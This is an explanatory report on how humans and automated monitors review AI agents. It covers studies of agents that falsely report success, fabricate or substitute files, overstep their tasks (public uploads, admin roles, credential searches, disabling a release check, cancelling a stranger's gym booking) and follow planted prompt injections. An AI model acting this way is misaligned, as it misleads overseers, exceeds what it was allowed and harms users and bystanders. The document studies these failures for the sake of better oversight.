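An agent's closing report is text generated by the model, and nothing ensures that it matches the trace. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents do when they can't complete a task. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in areas such as medicine and finance, each with a broken tool or missing file that the task depended on. An agent could pass by admitting the problem.

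The paper calls a run deceptive if the final report would persuade the user that the task had succeeded when the trace shows that it had not. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and a reviewer doesn't need to establish one. GPT-5 was one of the 11 models and also judged the answers.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
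| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Answered without saying so | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no download tool | Didn't report that the download had failed | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| There was no download tool | Made up the file and saved it | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
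| The file to download didn't exist | Made up the file and saved it | 45.0% | 0–70% |

The made-up files are the hardest for a reviewer to detect, because someone who doubts the report and opens the folder will find a file with the right name and plausible contents. The reviewer can detect the fabrication from the trace, where the file comes from a call that writes text to disk and no download succeeded. GPT-5 also wrote such files but consistently labelled them as synthetic, which the researchers counted as honest.

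A substituted file is easier to miss in a trace than an invented one. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to check an invoice against purchase order 2207. The agent gets an error when it tries to open the order, so it reads a file called "2207_draft" from the same folder instead. It then proposes the payment, with a note that the amount matches the purchase order. Every call after the failed one succeeded, and the amount does match the draft. Only a reviewer who compares the file name in the trace with the one in the request will notice that the agent never checked the final order.

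Guo and colleagues suggest that models behave this way because training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and because a tool's failure reaches the model as one more line of text, which it can treat as a minor glitch. The wording of the task also mattered. Many of the reading tasks required a fixed format, such as picking one of several options. When the researchers removed this requirement, the rates for three of the worst models fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the rates still ranged from 25% to 50%. The study didn't test adding a "could not complete" option to the required format, though an organisation could easily try this.

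Newer models do better when nothing in the task encourages deception. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions of each task had the same facts and tools, but one added something that might encourage deception: pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. In the plain versions of the tasks about reporting what tools had done, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 2.2% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 23.8%, with the other models in between. With the added encouragement, the rates ranged from 27.1% to 80.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 results because the tasks differ. They also don't measure the rate in ordinary office work, because the situations were designed to tempt the agent.

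Task length made a large difference. In long tasks, where new facts required the agent to correct its earlier work, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.3% of the plain versions, compared with 9.3% in the tool-reporting tasks. Coding tasks had the lowest average rate under encouragement, perhaps because anyone can run the tests to see whether the code works. Weak checking, such as trusting the agent's claim to have reviewed a file, raised the rate for every model in the tool-reporting tasks. An organisation that relies on the agent's word may therefore receive more false reports and miss more of them.

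Some false reports come from misreading a tool's output. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, separates these errors from errors in calling the tool. An agent might take a case from 2018 for one from 2008, or read only the first of five statutes. In these cases the call succeeded and the log holds the correct answer, so the reviewer has to open the result as well as confirm that the agent made the call.

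### What software should check, and what needs a person

Software should check anything that has a definite answer in a record the agent can't change. That covers whether the tool exists and is on the approved list, whether the arguments fit the format, whether the vendor number belongs to a real vendor, and whether a package is missing or only a few days old. People are slow at these comparisons, and there is little reason to show a reviewer a request that is bound to fail.

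For code, Shan and colleagues' StateMirror checks each call before it runs. It works out what the call assumes is there, such as a file or module, and looks for it. Of the calls it flagged, 94% were invalid. Its overall score implies that it caught about 72% of the invalid calls. It missed the rest partly because it lets a call through whenever it can't be sure. The best language model given the same job scored well below it and took a median of almost 18 seconds per call, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. When agents received StateMirror's warnings, they corrected at least 95% of the flagged calls without human help.

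Software can also do the first checks of an agent's report against the log. If the agent reports that it sent an email, the log should contain a successful call to the email tool. If it reports a download, the file shouldn't have come from the agent's own writing tool. The agencies recommend logging tool results in a form that people can read, giving agents no write access to the logs, and requiring agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from, so that reviewers know where to start checking. But no single log entry can confirm a statement like "the contract contains nothing unusual". The log can show that the agent opened the contract, but someone still has to read the contract to check the claim.

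The reviewer's time is better spent on questions that depend on the task, such as whether the vendor is the right one as well as a real one, whether the job needs this package, whether a draft purchase order is good enough, and whether an empty result would be surprising. If Chethan's agent had searched for station S3 instead of BOND-1, the identifier would have passed every check against the factory's records, but an engineer who knew how much trouble the bonding station had caused that week would have doubted the report.

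## Recognising unsafe plans and actions beyond the task

An unsafe plan is a proposed series of steps whose combined effect is harmful, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. A plan can be unsafe even if every instruction in it comes from the user, every tool exists and every statement is true. In overreach, a related problem, an agent acts beyond its task, with or without an attacker.

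### How a plan differs from a single action

Suppose an agent proposes to copy customer records into a test database and then give a contractor access to it. Each step is routine, but together they give the contractor access to the customer records. A reviewer may well approve both requests if they arrive on different days, but has a chance to see the problem if they appear in a single plan.

A single command can also contain several steps, because programmers often join commands on one line or write a script and then run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, treats joined commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and runs it, auto mode evaluates what the script does. Human reviewers should assess joined commands and scripts the same way.

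As in the invoice example, a plan can omit important details, such as the account a payment will go to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan before any consequential work begins and requiring a separate confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope.

### Why users refuse more plans than actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may review plans more carefully, but there are also more ordinary explanations for the difference.

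Plans are rarer than requests to approve individual actions, and users tend to ask for one when there is more to disagree about. *Plan Mode*, xAI's guide to a similar feature in its coding agent, recommends the feature for unclear requirements and for restructuring that would have a large impact, and advises users to skip it for obvious bug fixes. Plans are also easier to read than shell commands. Most individual requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval.

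Refusing a plan also takes little effort. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can answer a plan with two versions of "yes" or with "No, keep planning", which lets them tell the agent what to change. A user who dislikes a file name gives the same answer as one who has noticed that the plan deletes a database. Anthropic doesn't break the 39% down by reason, but much of it is probably a matter of taste.

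The gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for single requests could appear even if people were equally alert to danger in both settings. If 2% of plans and 2% of single requests were unsafe, and users rejected half of the unsafe ones in each group, those rejections would account for one percentage point of each rate. Users would have rejected the other 38% of plans and 2% of single requests for other reasons. The 39% rate is therefore decent evidence that people read plans, but weak evidence that they notice the unsafe ones.

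### What to test a plan for

A reviewer who wants to judge safety separately from taste can put six questions to a plan:

- Scope: does each step serve the request, and would the user expect a step of that kind?
- Reversibility: if a step goes wrong, who can undo it, and how long would that take?
- Reach: how many systems, records or people does it affect, and do any of them belong to someone else?
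- Privileges: what access does the agent need, and would less be enough?
- Data leaving the organisation: where does the information end up, and who can read it there?
- Stopping points: where must the agent wait for a person, and what will that person be able to see?

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on how the agent does it. Erasing a file and moving it to a recycle bin both tidy the folder, but only the move is easy to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends drafts, recycle bins, staged work and dry runs, which report what would change without changing it. A reviewer can often ask for one of these instead of refusing the whole plan.

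A vague target is reason enough to hold a step, because the reviewer cannot tell how far the action would reach. Auto mode blocks some bulk deletions if the command names its target only through a placeholder whose value the reviewer cannot see. Naming the exact path clears the block. A human reviewer asked to approve "Delete the old test accounts" has the same difficulty, which a list of 14 account names would resolve.

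Stopping points are most useful just before a step that does badly on the other tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest human checkpoints before system resets, network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. A final "report to the user" comes too late to prevent any of the plan's actions.

### Overreach without an attacker

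Anthropic distinguishes two ways an agent can overreach without outside influence. One is what it calls overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. The other is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy. Both can look like sensible problem-solving.

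Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- An upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
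- Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

The tests for reach, privileges and data leaving the organisation would each catch one of these. Comparing the action with the request would also have caught the report and billing cases. Anthropic chose the examples to show auto mode working, so they illustrate what overreach looks like but not how common it is.

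The company's incident log contains smaller cases. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development of the code), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. When a login failed, an agent began searching configuration files for other credentials. When a check before a software release failed, an agent tried again with the check turned off.

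The public upload, the search for credentials and the skipped check all came right after something went wrong. An obstacle forces the agent to choose a new approach, which the user has not seen. So a failed call in the trace is a good reason to read the next proposed action more slowly.

Anthropic instructs its automated reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix. These rules also suit human reviewers, but they are harder to apply than they sound. Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly treated a genuine sign of consent as covering the action. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but hadn't mentioned force-pushing,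 which overwrites a branch's history on the server.

People can make the same error, especially when they have just approved something similar. Overreaching actions also tend to be mixed in with actions the task needs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) recreated this mixture with 11 required actions and 7 overreaching ones.

### Meeting the letter of the goal

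In August 2026 an Australian man's attempt to book a gym class became national news. Android Authority identifies him as Andrew, an employee of an AI company, who was using OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the system was supposed to allow.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found that users could cancel each other's reservations, and used this to remove a stranger from the list. In a statement the day after the first news report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

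The agency connects the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew wanted a better place on the list, and removing someone ahead of him would move him up. The six agencies' joint guidance gives a workplace example in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because installing them requires a restart.

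The gym case was also overreach, since Andrew asked a question and the agent responded by acting. But specification gaming can happen even when the agent has clear authority to act. Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to make sure no invoices are overdue by Friday. It could check the invoices and pay the valid ones, or it could move every due date back by a month. Either way, Friday's report would show no overdue invoices.

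A reviewer can look for this by asking how the agent could reach the target without doing what the user wants, and checking whether the plan rules that out. The plan "Resolve overdue invoices" doesn't, because it covers both methods. The same question applies to a coding agent that has to make all tests pass, since it could delete the failing ones. Auto mode blocks the deletion of security tests, but a reviewer also needs to watch for the deletion of ordinary tests.

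The wording of the approval request also matters. If OpenClaw had asked to "update waiting list position", Andrew might easily have agreed. He would have found it much easier to refuse a request to "cancel another customer's place", which describes the same action.

### One plan put through the tests

In an invented example, a finance manager tells an agent, "We have duplicate supplier records. Clean them up before Friday's payment run." The agent proposes five steps.

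| Step | What the tests bring out | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for vendor records that share a name or tax number | The agent only reads data, and the request plainly covers this | Allow |
| 2. Save the suspected duplicates in a spreadsheet in the finance folder | The spreadsheet will contain bank details, so it matters who can open the folder | Allow if only finance staff have access |
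| 3. Merge each pair, keep the newer bank details and delete the older record | The deletion may be permanent, the number of suppliers is unknown, the agent needs the right to change bank details, and nobody checks the pairs first | Refuse |
| 4. Move unpaid invoices to the merged records | This is harmless by itself, but it directs Friday's payments to whichever accounts step 3 kept | Allow only after repairing step 3 |
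| 5. Email the finance manager a summary | The email stays inside the company, but arrives after the changes | Allow |

Step 3 could cause serious harm, even though it looks routine. Keeping the newer details is a reasonable default for a phone number or postal address, but not for a bank account. If a fraudster has tricked someone into creating a second record for a real supplier, the fraudster's record is the newer one, and steps 3 and 4 would move all of that supplier's unpaid invoices to it. Some pairs may also not be duplicates, since two branches of one company can share a name and a tax number.

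The reviewer could replace step 3 with this:

> For each suspected pair, list both account numbers and the date each record was created, then stop. When the finance manager has chosen which record to keep, block the other one. Do not delete any record or change any bank details.

Blocking a record is easy to reverse, and the agent no longer needs the right to edit bank details. The manager sees how many suppliers are involved before anything changes, and can phone any supplier whose two account numbers differ. Step 4 then moves invoices only to records she has chosen.

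The original step was also hard to judge because it combined a merger, a choice of bank account and a deletion. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, participants could edit, add, delete or split steps. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so a step containing two actions could lose one. Splitting is also useful for safety, because a deletion is easier to notice on its own line.

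### Agents depart from approved plans

An agent may not follow even a well-corrected plan. In most systems, the plan is just more text for the model to read, and nothing forces the next tool call to match it.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents follow their own plans. Three open-weight models wrote plans, then worked on the tasks with the plans available to read. A program checked whether each run contained every planned step in order, ignoring any extra actions in between. On three benchmarks, covering simulated household tasks, websites and coding, the agents followed their plans in about 22% to 45% of runs, except for one model that did so in only 12% of coding runs. On a fourth benchmark, also about using websites, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs.

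The agents followed longer plans much less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Stronger models may do better.

The measurement is also rough. When two people judged a sample of the household runs, their agreement scored 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program agreed with each of them about as well. A reviewer who compares a trace with a plan should expect some cases to be hard to judge.

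As a test of safety, the measure is too strict because an agent that skips a needless look-up fails, and too lenient because an agent that completes every step but also deletes an unrelated folder passes. The figures show that plans do not reliably predict what agents do, but they do not measure how often departures from the plan cause harm.

Some departures from a plan improve the result. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four older or smaller models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easier bugs, where the description probably contained enough information. Without a plan, agents fixed some bugs they had failed to fix with one, in some cases because the plan had led them to write a faulty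 test and then struggle to pass it. Overall, though, all four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without it.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why agents depart from their plans. One is that models follow habits from training. When told to change the code before writing the test, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first. The other is that the plan influences the model less as error messages and file contents pile up during a long run. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates across the models, but clearly improved compliance for only one.

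Software can make an agent follow a plan more closely by giving it one step at a time. When Oota and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, and on coding from 36% to 44%. The 92% came from a method that carries out several plans and keeps the best result, which accounts for some of the gain and is no use for payments. Step-by-step control also sets only the order of the work, so within a step such as "merge the records", the model would still choose which bank account to keep.

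Reviewers also shouldn't relax because a plan reads well. In the household tasks, the correlation between a plan's quality, as scored by another model, and the success of the run was never stronger than 0.18, though most plans scored near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with success.

### When to require a fresh approval

If every departure from the plan triggered a new approval request, most runs on three of Oota and colleagues' benchmarks would have stopped at least once, and reviewers would again face the stream of prompts that plan review was supposed to reduce. A better rule is to ask again only when a departure would change the answer to one of the six tests.

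Under the repaired supplier plan, an extra search of the vendor list needs no new approval. The agent should stop if it finds 600 pairs when the manager expected six, if it wants to send the spreadsheet to an outside accountant, or if it lacks permission to block a record and proposes deleting it instead. Skipping the manager's decision always requires a new approval, because the reviewer accepted the plan on the understanding that the manager would make that decision. A discovery that undermines the plan, such as the mismatched bank account in the invoice example, also requires a new approval, even if the agent is still following every step.

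The rule that an agent never decides when it needs approval also applies when it departs from its task. The six agencies also recommend that organisations compare an agent's current objective with the approved one before it acts, and watch for mismatches between its stated intentions and its behaviour. Fixed limits are easier to enforce, because a rule that blocks the deletion tool works however the agent interprets the plan. Anthropic warns that auto mode can lose a limit stated only in conversation, because it rereads such limits from the transcript, which the software shortens when a conversation gets long.

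A new approval should be narrow. To lift an auto mode block, a user generally has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough, but also naming the branch can be. The approval covers only that action unless the user clearly grants it for longer.

Approving a plan in Claude Code can reduce later review. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, or approve it and keep reviewing each edit. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, the first choice turns off nearly all further prompts. The user is therefore deciding both whether the plan is sound and whether anyone will check what the agent does next. For a plan with an irreversible step, it is safer to keep individual approvals and add a rule that forces a prompt for that step.

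## How often reviewers catch bad actions

Researchers can't calculate a miss rate from an approval log, so they usually measure it by planting bad actions themselves. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results varied widely. In one experiment, people caught about one in seven dangerous commands, while players of a browser game caught about two in three threats and almost nine in ten of the most destructive commands. Much of this variation probably comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

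### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic published the largest of the controlled experiments in August 2026, in its post on auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

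Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode let through. Testers would therefore have added little as a second check, raising the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. They refused about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, well below their overall rate, so those commands were apparently harder for people too.

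Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Ordinary Claude Code users turn down about 3% of requests. If testers refused other requests at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command than any other.

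Fatigue or habit is the most likely reason for the drop, but the experiment can't confirm this. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

The 13.6% figure also has limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. Anthropic published neither the commands nor the testers' false alarm rate, and it has a commercial interest in auto mode doing well. But even if developers working on their own code were three times as likely to catch such commands, they would still miss about 59% of them.

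### People who were looking for threats

Players of a browser game did much better, and they knew what to look for. The game asks players to approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's developer analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat.

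| Kind of command | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a job that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading stored cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players did worst on commands with familiar names. "npm run analyze" runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under "analyze", which is normally harmless. In the game, the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that this script also sent data to an outside server. Players still approved the command 64.7% of the time, the highest miss rate among the game's 37 threats. On average, they approved three such commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent data out or ran outside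 code.

Players also blocked many safe commands. They blocked one that clears out old build files 45% of the time, and one that points the project to a company's internal package server 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything. Catching every threat is also less impressive than it sounds, because a typical run has around ten commands, three or four of them threats.

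Some commands had no clear right answer. Players split almost evenly over whether to let the agent read a settings file in which some developers keep passwords and others keep nothing sensitive. A developer would know whether their own file held passwords, but the players had no way to tell.

The game's developer doesn't present it as an academic study. One person could play several runs, and anyone who played more than once had already seen some of the threats. Miss rates rose towards the end of a run, but players had little time left by then, so the rise may have come from hurry rather than fatigue.

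People without a software background did about as well in a calmer setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files, in which some of its actions went beyond the user's request. Those who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who had first set standing rules. Most of the rule-setting group had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, and the group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. In a third group, a model reviewed each action and about 46% of the overreaching ones went through, so an automated reviewer doesn't always beat people by the margin Anthropic measured.

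### Errors in finished work

Judging finished work takes longer than answering a prompt, and people can miss an error even after testing the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

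Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the code had to add a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got.

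| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

For reviewers who only have to refuse bad work, not fix it, the more relevant figure is at least 32 of 71, or 45%. Participants made no check of their own in six cases. More often, they went wrong in choosing what to check. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. The share who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

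In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested people on problems that were harder to see. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with realistic documents and a working email program, and recruited 303 people online to complete three tasks each with an AI agent. Every task contained an attack on the agent. In one, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour that candidate. In another, a corrupted tool description made it add $10 to one taxi company's fare. In a third, an agent that had arranged a medical appointment copied information about the user's heart surgery into a flight booking.

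The researchers then asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could also describe the attack.

Neither figure is quite a catch rate, because participants didn't have to refuse anything. Describing the attack is also more than a reviewer needs to do, since someone who sees heart surgery mentioned in a flight booking can delete it without knowing how it got there. Every task included an attack, so there is no false alarm rate. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, and elsewhere it reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. That would make sense if the 8.6% is a rate per task, because each person had three chances to notice an attack.

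Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox". With the general disclaimer, 6.8% of people with technical expertise noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of the others. With only 69 experts and 114 others, that gap could easily be chance. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Expertise doesn't appear to have helped people notice attacks.

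Programming skill did seem to help in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One possible reason for the difference from HAT-Lab is that a good programmer could find these defects by testing the code, while the HAT-Lab attacks were in what the agent had read, remembered or received from its tools. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference to the programmers' results.

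Stronger warnings raised the share of people who noticed an attack in HAT-Lab. The share was 20% with a reminder beside each of the agent's answers, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the user when the output looked suspicious. Many who missed the attacks trusted agents more afterwards, and some said the warnings had made them feel safe.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Supervision looks more effective in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dark patterns are web designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data or a false claim that stock is running out. Tang and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. The 22 participants used eight of the sites themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the task on the other eight. They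 could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

The paper reports that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but its detailed results show an improvement in only ten, with a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two. If all tasks count equally, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising the agent.

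The agent was responsible for part of this result. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks are a better test of the supervisor. People avoided the manipulation in 54% of them on average when supervising the agent and 33% when working alone, so supervision still seems to have helped.

Supervisors often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They were slightly less likely to report noticing a manipulation than people working alone. Stopping at the first surprise is sensible, but these participants lost nothing by stopping, and someone who needed the purchase might have let the agent continue. Only 10 to 12 people supervised or performed each task,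 so one or two people could account for the differences between the groups.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Miss rates differed most between Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and the game's players, who missed 12% of obviously destructive ones. Anthropic's commands may have been less blatant, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

| Study | How common the bad actions were | What people knew beforehand | What counted as a catch | Catch rate |
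|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Someone was evaluating them | Refusing the command | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | Some commands were attacks | Denying the command | About 66% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 7 of 18 actions | They had judged eight sample actions | Refusing the action | About 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in a third of tasks | The checks were incomplete | Fixing the defect | 39% |
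| Li and colleagues | An attack in every task | A general disclaimer | Reporting something unusual | 8.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | A manipulation on every site | Nothing about manipulation | Avoiding the manipulation | 85% on average |

The game's players saw a threat about every third command, and each mistake froze the game for a few seconds, so they soon learned to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, often after dozens of harmless ones. Many working reviewers also see mostly harmless actions. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, head of security at the financial technology company Infineo, guesses that perhaps 99% of what reviewers see from an AI is fine, which gets them used to approving it.

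But frequent attacks didn't help the people in HAT-Lab, who faced one in every task. Someone who never notices an attack has no reason to think attacks are common. Frequency probably helps only when people find out what they missed.

The best evidence for this comes from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing the results of their work, 51% in the next three. One participant, who had expected to pass all three of the first tasks but failed one, said the failure made them suspect "a trap". Participants checked about as often in the later tasks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

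The effect of a visible failure may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

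Nobody in these experiments stood to lose their own data or money. One of the programmers said they would have checked more in a high-stakes task. Li and colleagues argue that awareness of risk isn't enough, because participants rated an attack on a medical task as the most serious but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, participants rated the attack after the questionnaire had described it to them, so the ratings don't show that they saw the danger while working. People probably check more carefully when the work is their own, and they also know more about it, but these studies can't show how much difference that makes.

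How easily people could see a problem also affected whether they caught it. In HAT-Lab, the interrupting alert raised the share of people who noticed an attack from 6% to 40% when the agent was writing cover letters, where they could check the wording at a glance. The alert raised the share only from 8% to 15% when the task was comparing transport options, where they would have had to check the prices. Similarly, the players in the game who stopped most of the openly destructive commands approved a harmful script with a familiar name.

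Most of these studies also report no overall false alarm rate, so some of the spread in catch rates may come from how readily people refused actions. Signal detection theory treats this separately from how well they could tell bad actions from good ones.

### What happens in ordinary work

Figures from real use are harder to interpret, because nobody planted the bad actions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted records in a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but a model graded the sessions, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. Manual approval also doesn't always mean that a person approved every command,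 since nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code changes proposed by agents, reports that approval rates rose over time, by about nine percentage points for GitHub's Copilot. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, the rise was similar for Copilot, Codex and Devin. The rise is consistent with reviewers becoming more lenient, but the agents may all have improved over the same period.

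Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

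These volunteers may not be typical, and how careful people say they are is a poor predictor of what they catch. In HAT-Lab, people who said beforehand that they often double-check AI output noticed attacks at almost exactly the same rate as everyone else, about 8%. The survey answers are more useful for showing where people focus. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. That should help them catch openly destructive commands, but it should help less with a harmful script that has an ordinary name.

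After a reviewer refuses a request, the agent may continue the task another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex then stopped asking and carried on with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had set. An experiment that counts each refusal as a catch doesn't measure what the agent does next.

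Reviewers can resist deliberate pressure. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried and failed to persuade a person to approve harmful code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. But many actions never reach a reviewer. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

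## Why reviewers miss bad actions, and what better information changes

A reviewer who approves a bad action may have been unable to tell it from a harmless one, or may have felt some suspicion but not enough to refuse. The miss rate alone doesn't show which happened. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or rare things, uses two numbers to distinguish these cases.

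### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every approval request arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad requests arouse more on average, but the level varies for both kinds, and some harmless requests look odd for innocent reasons. In the simplest version, the suspicion levels for harmless and bad requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer refuses a request whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold.

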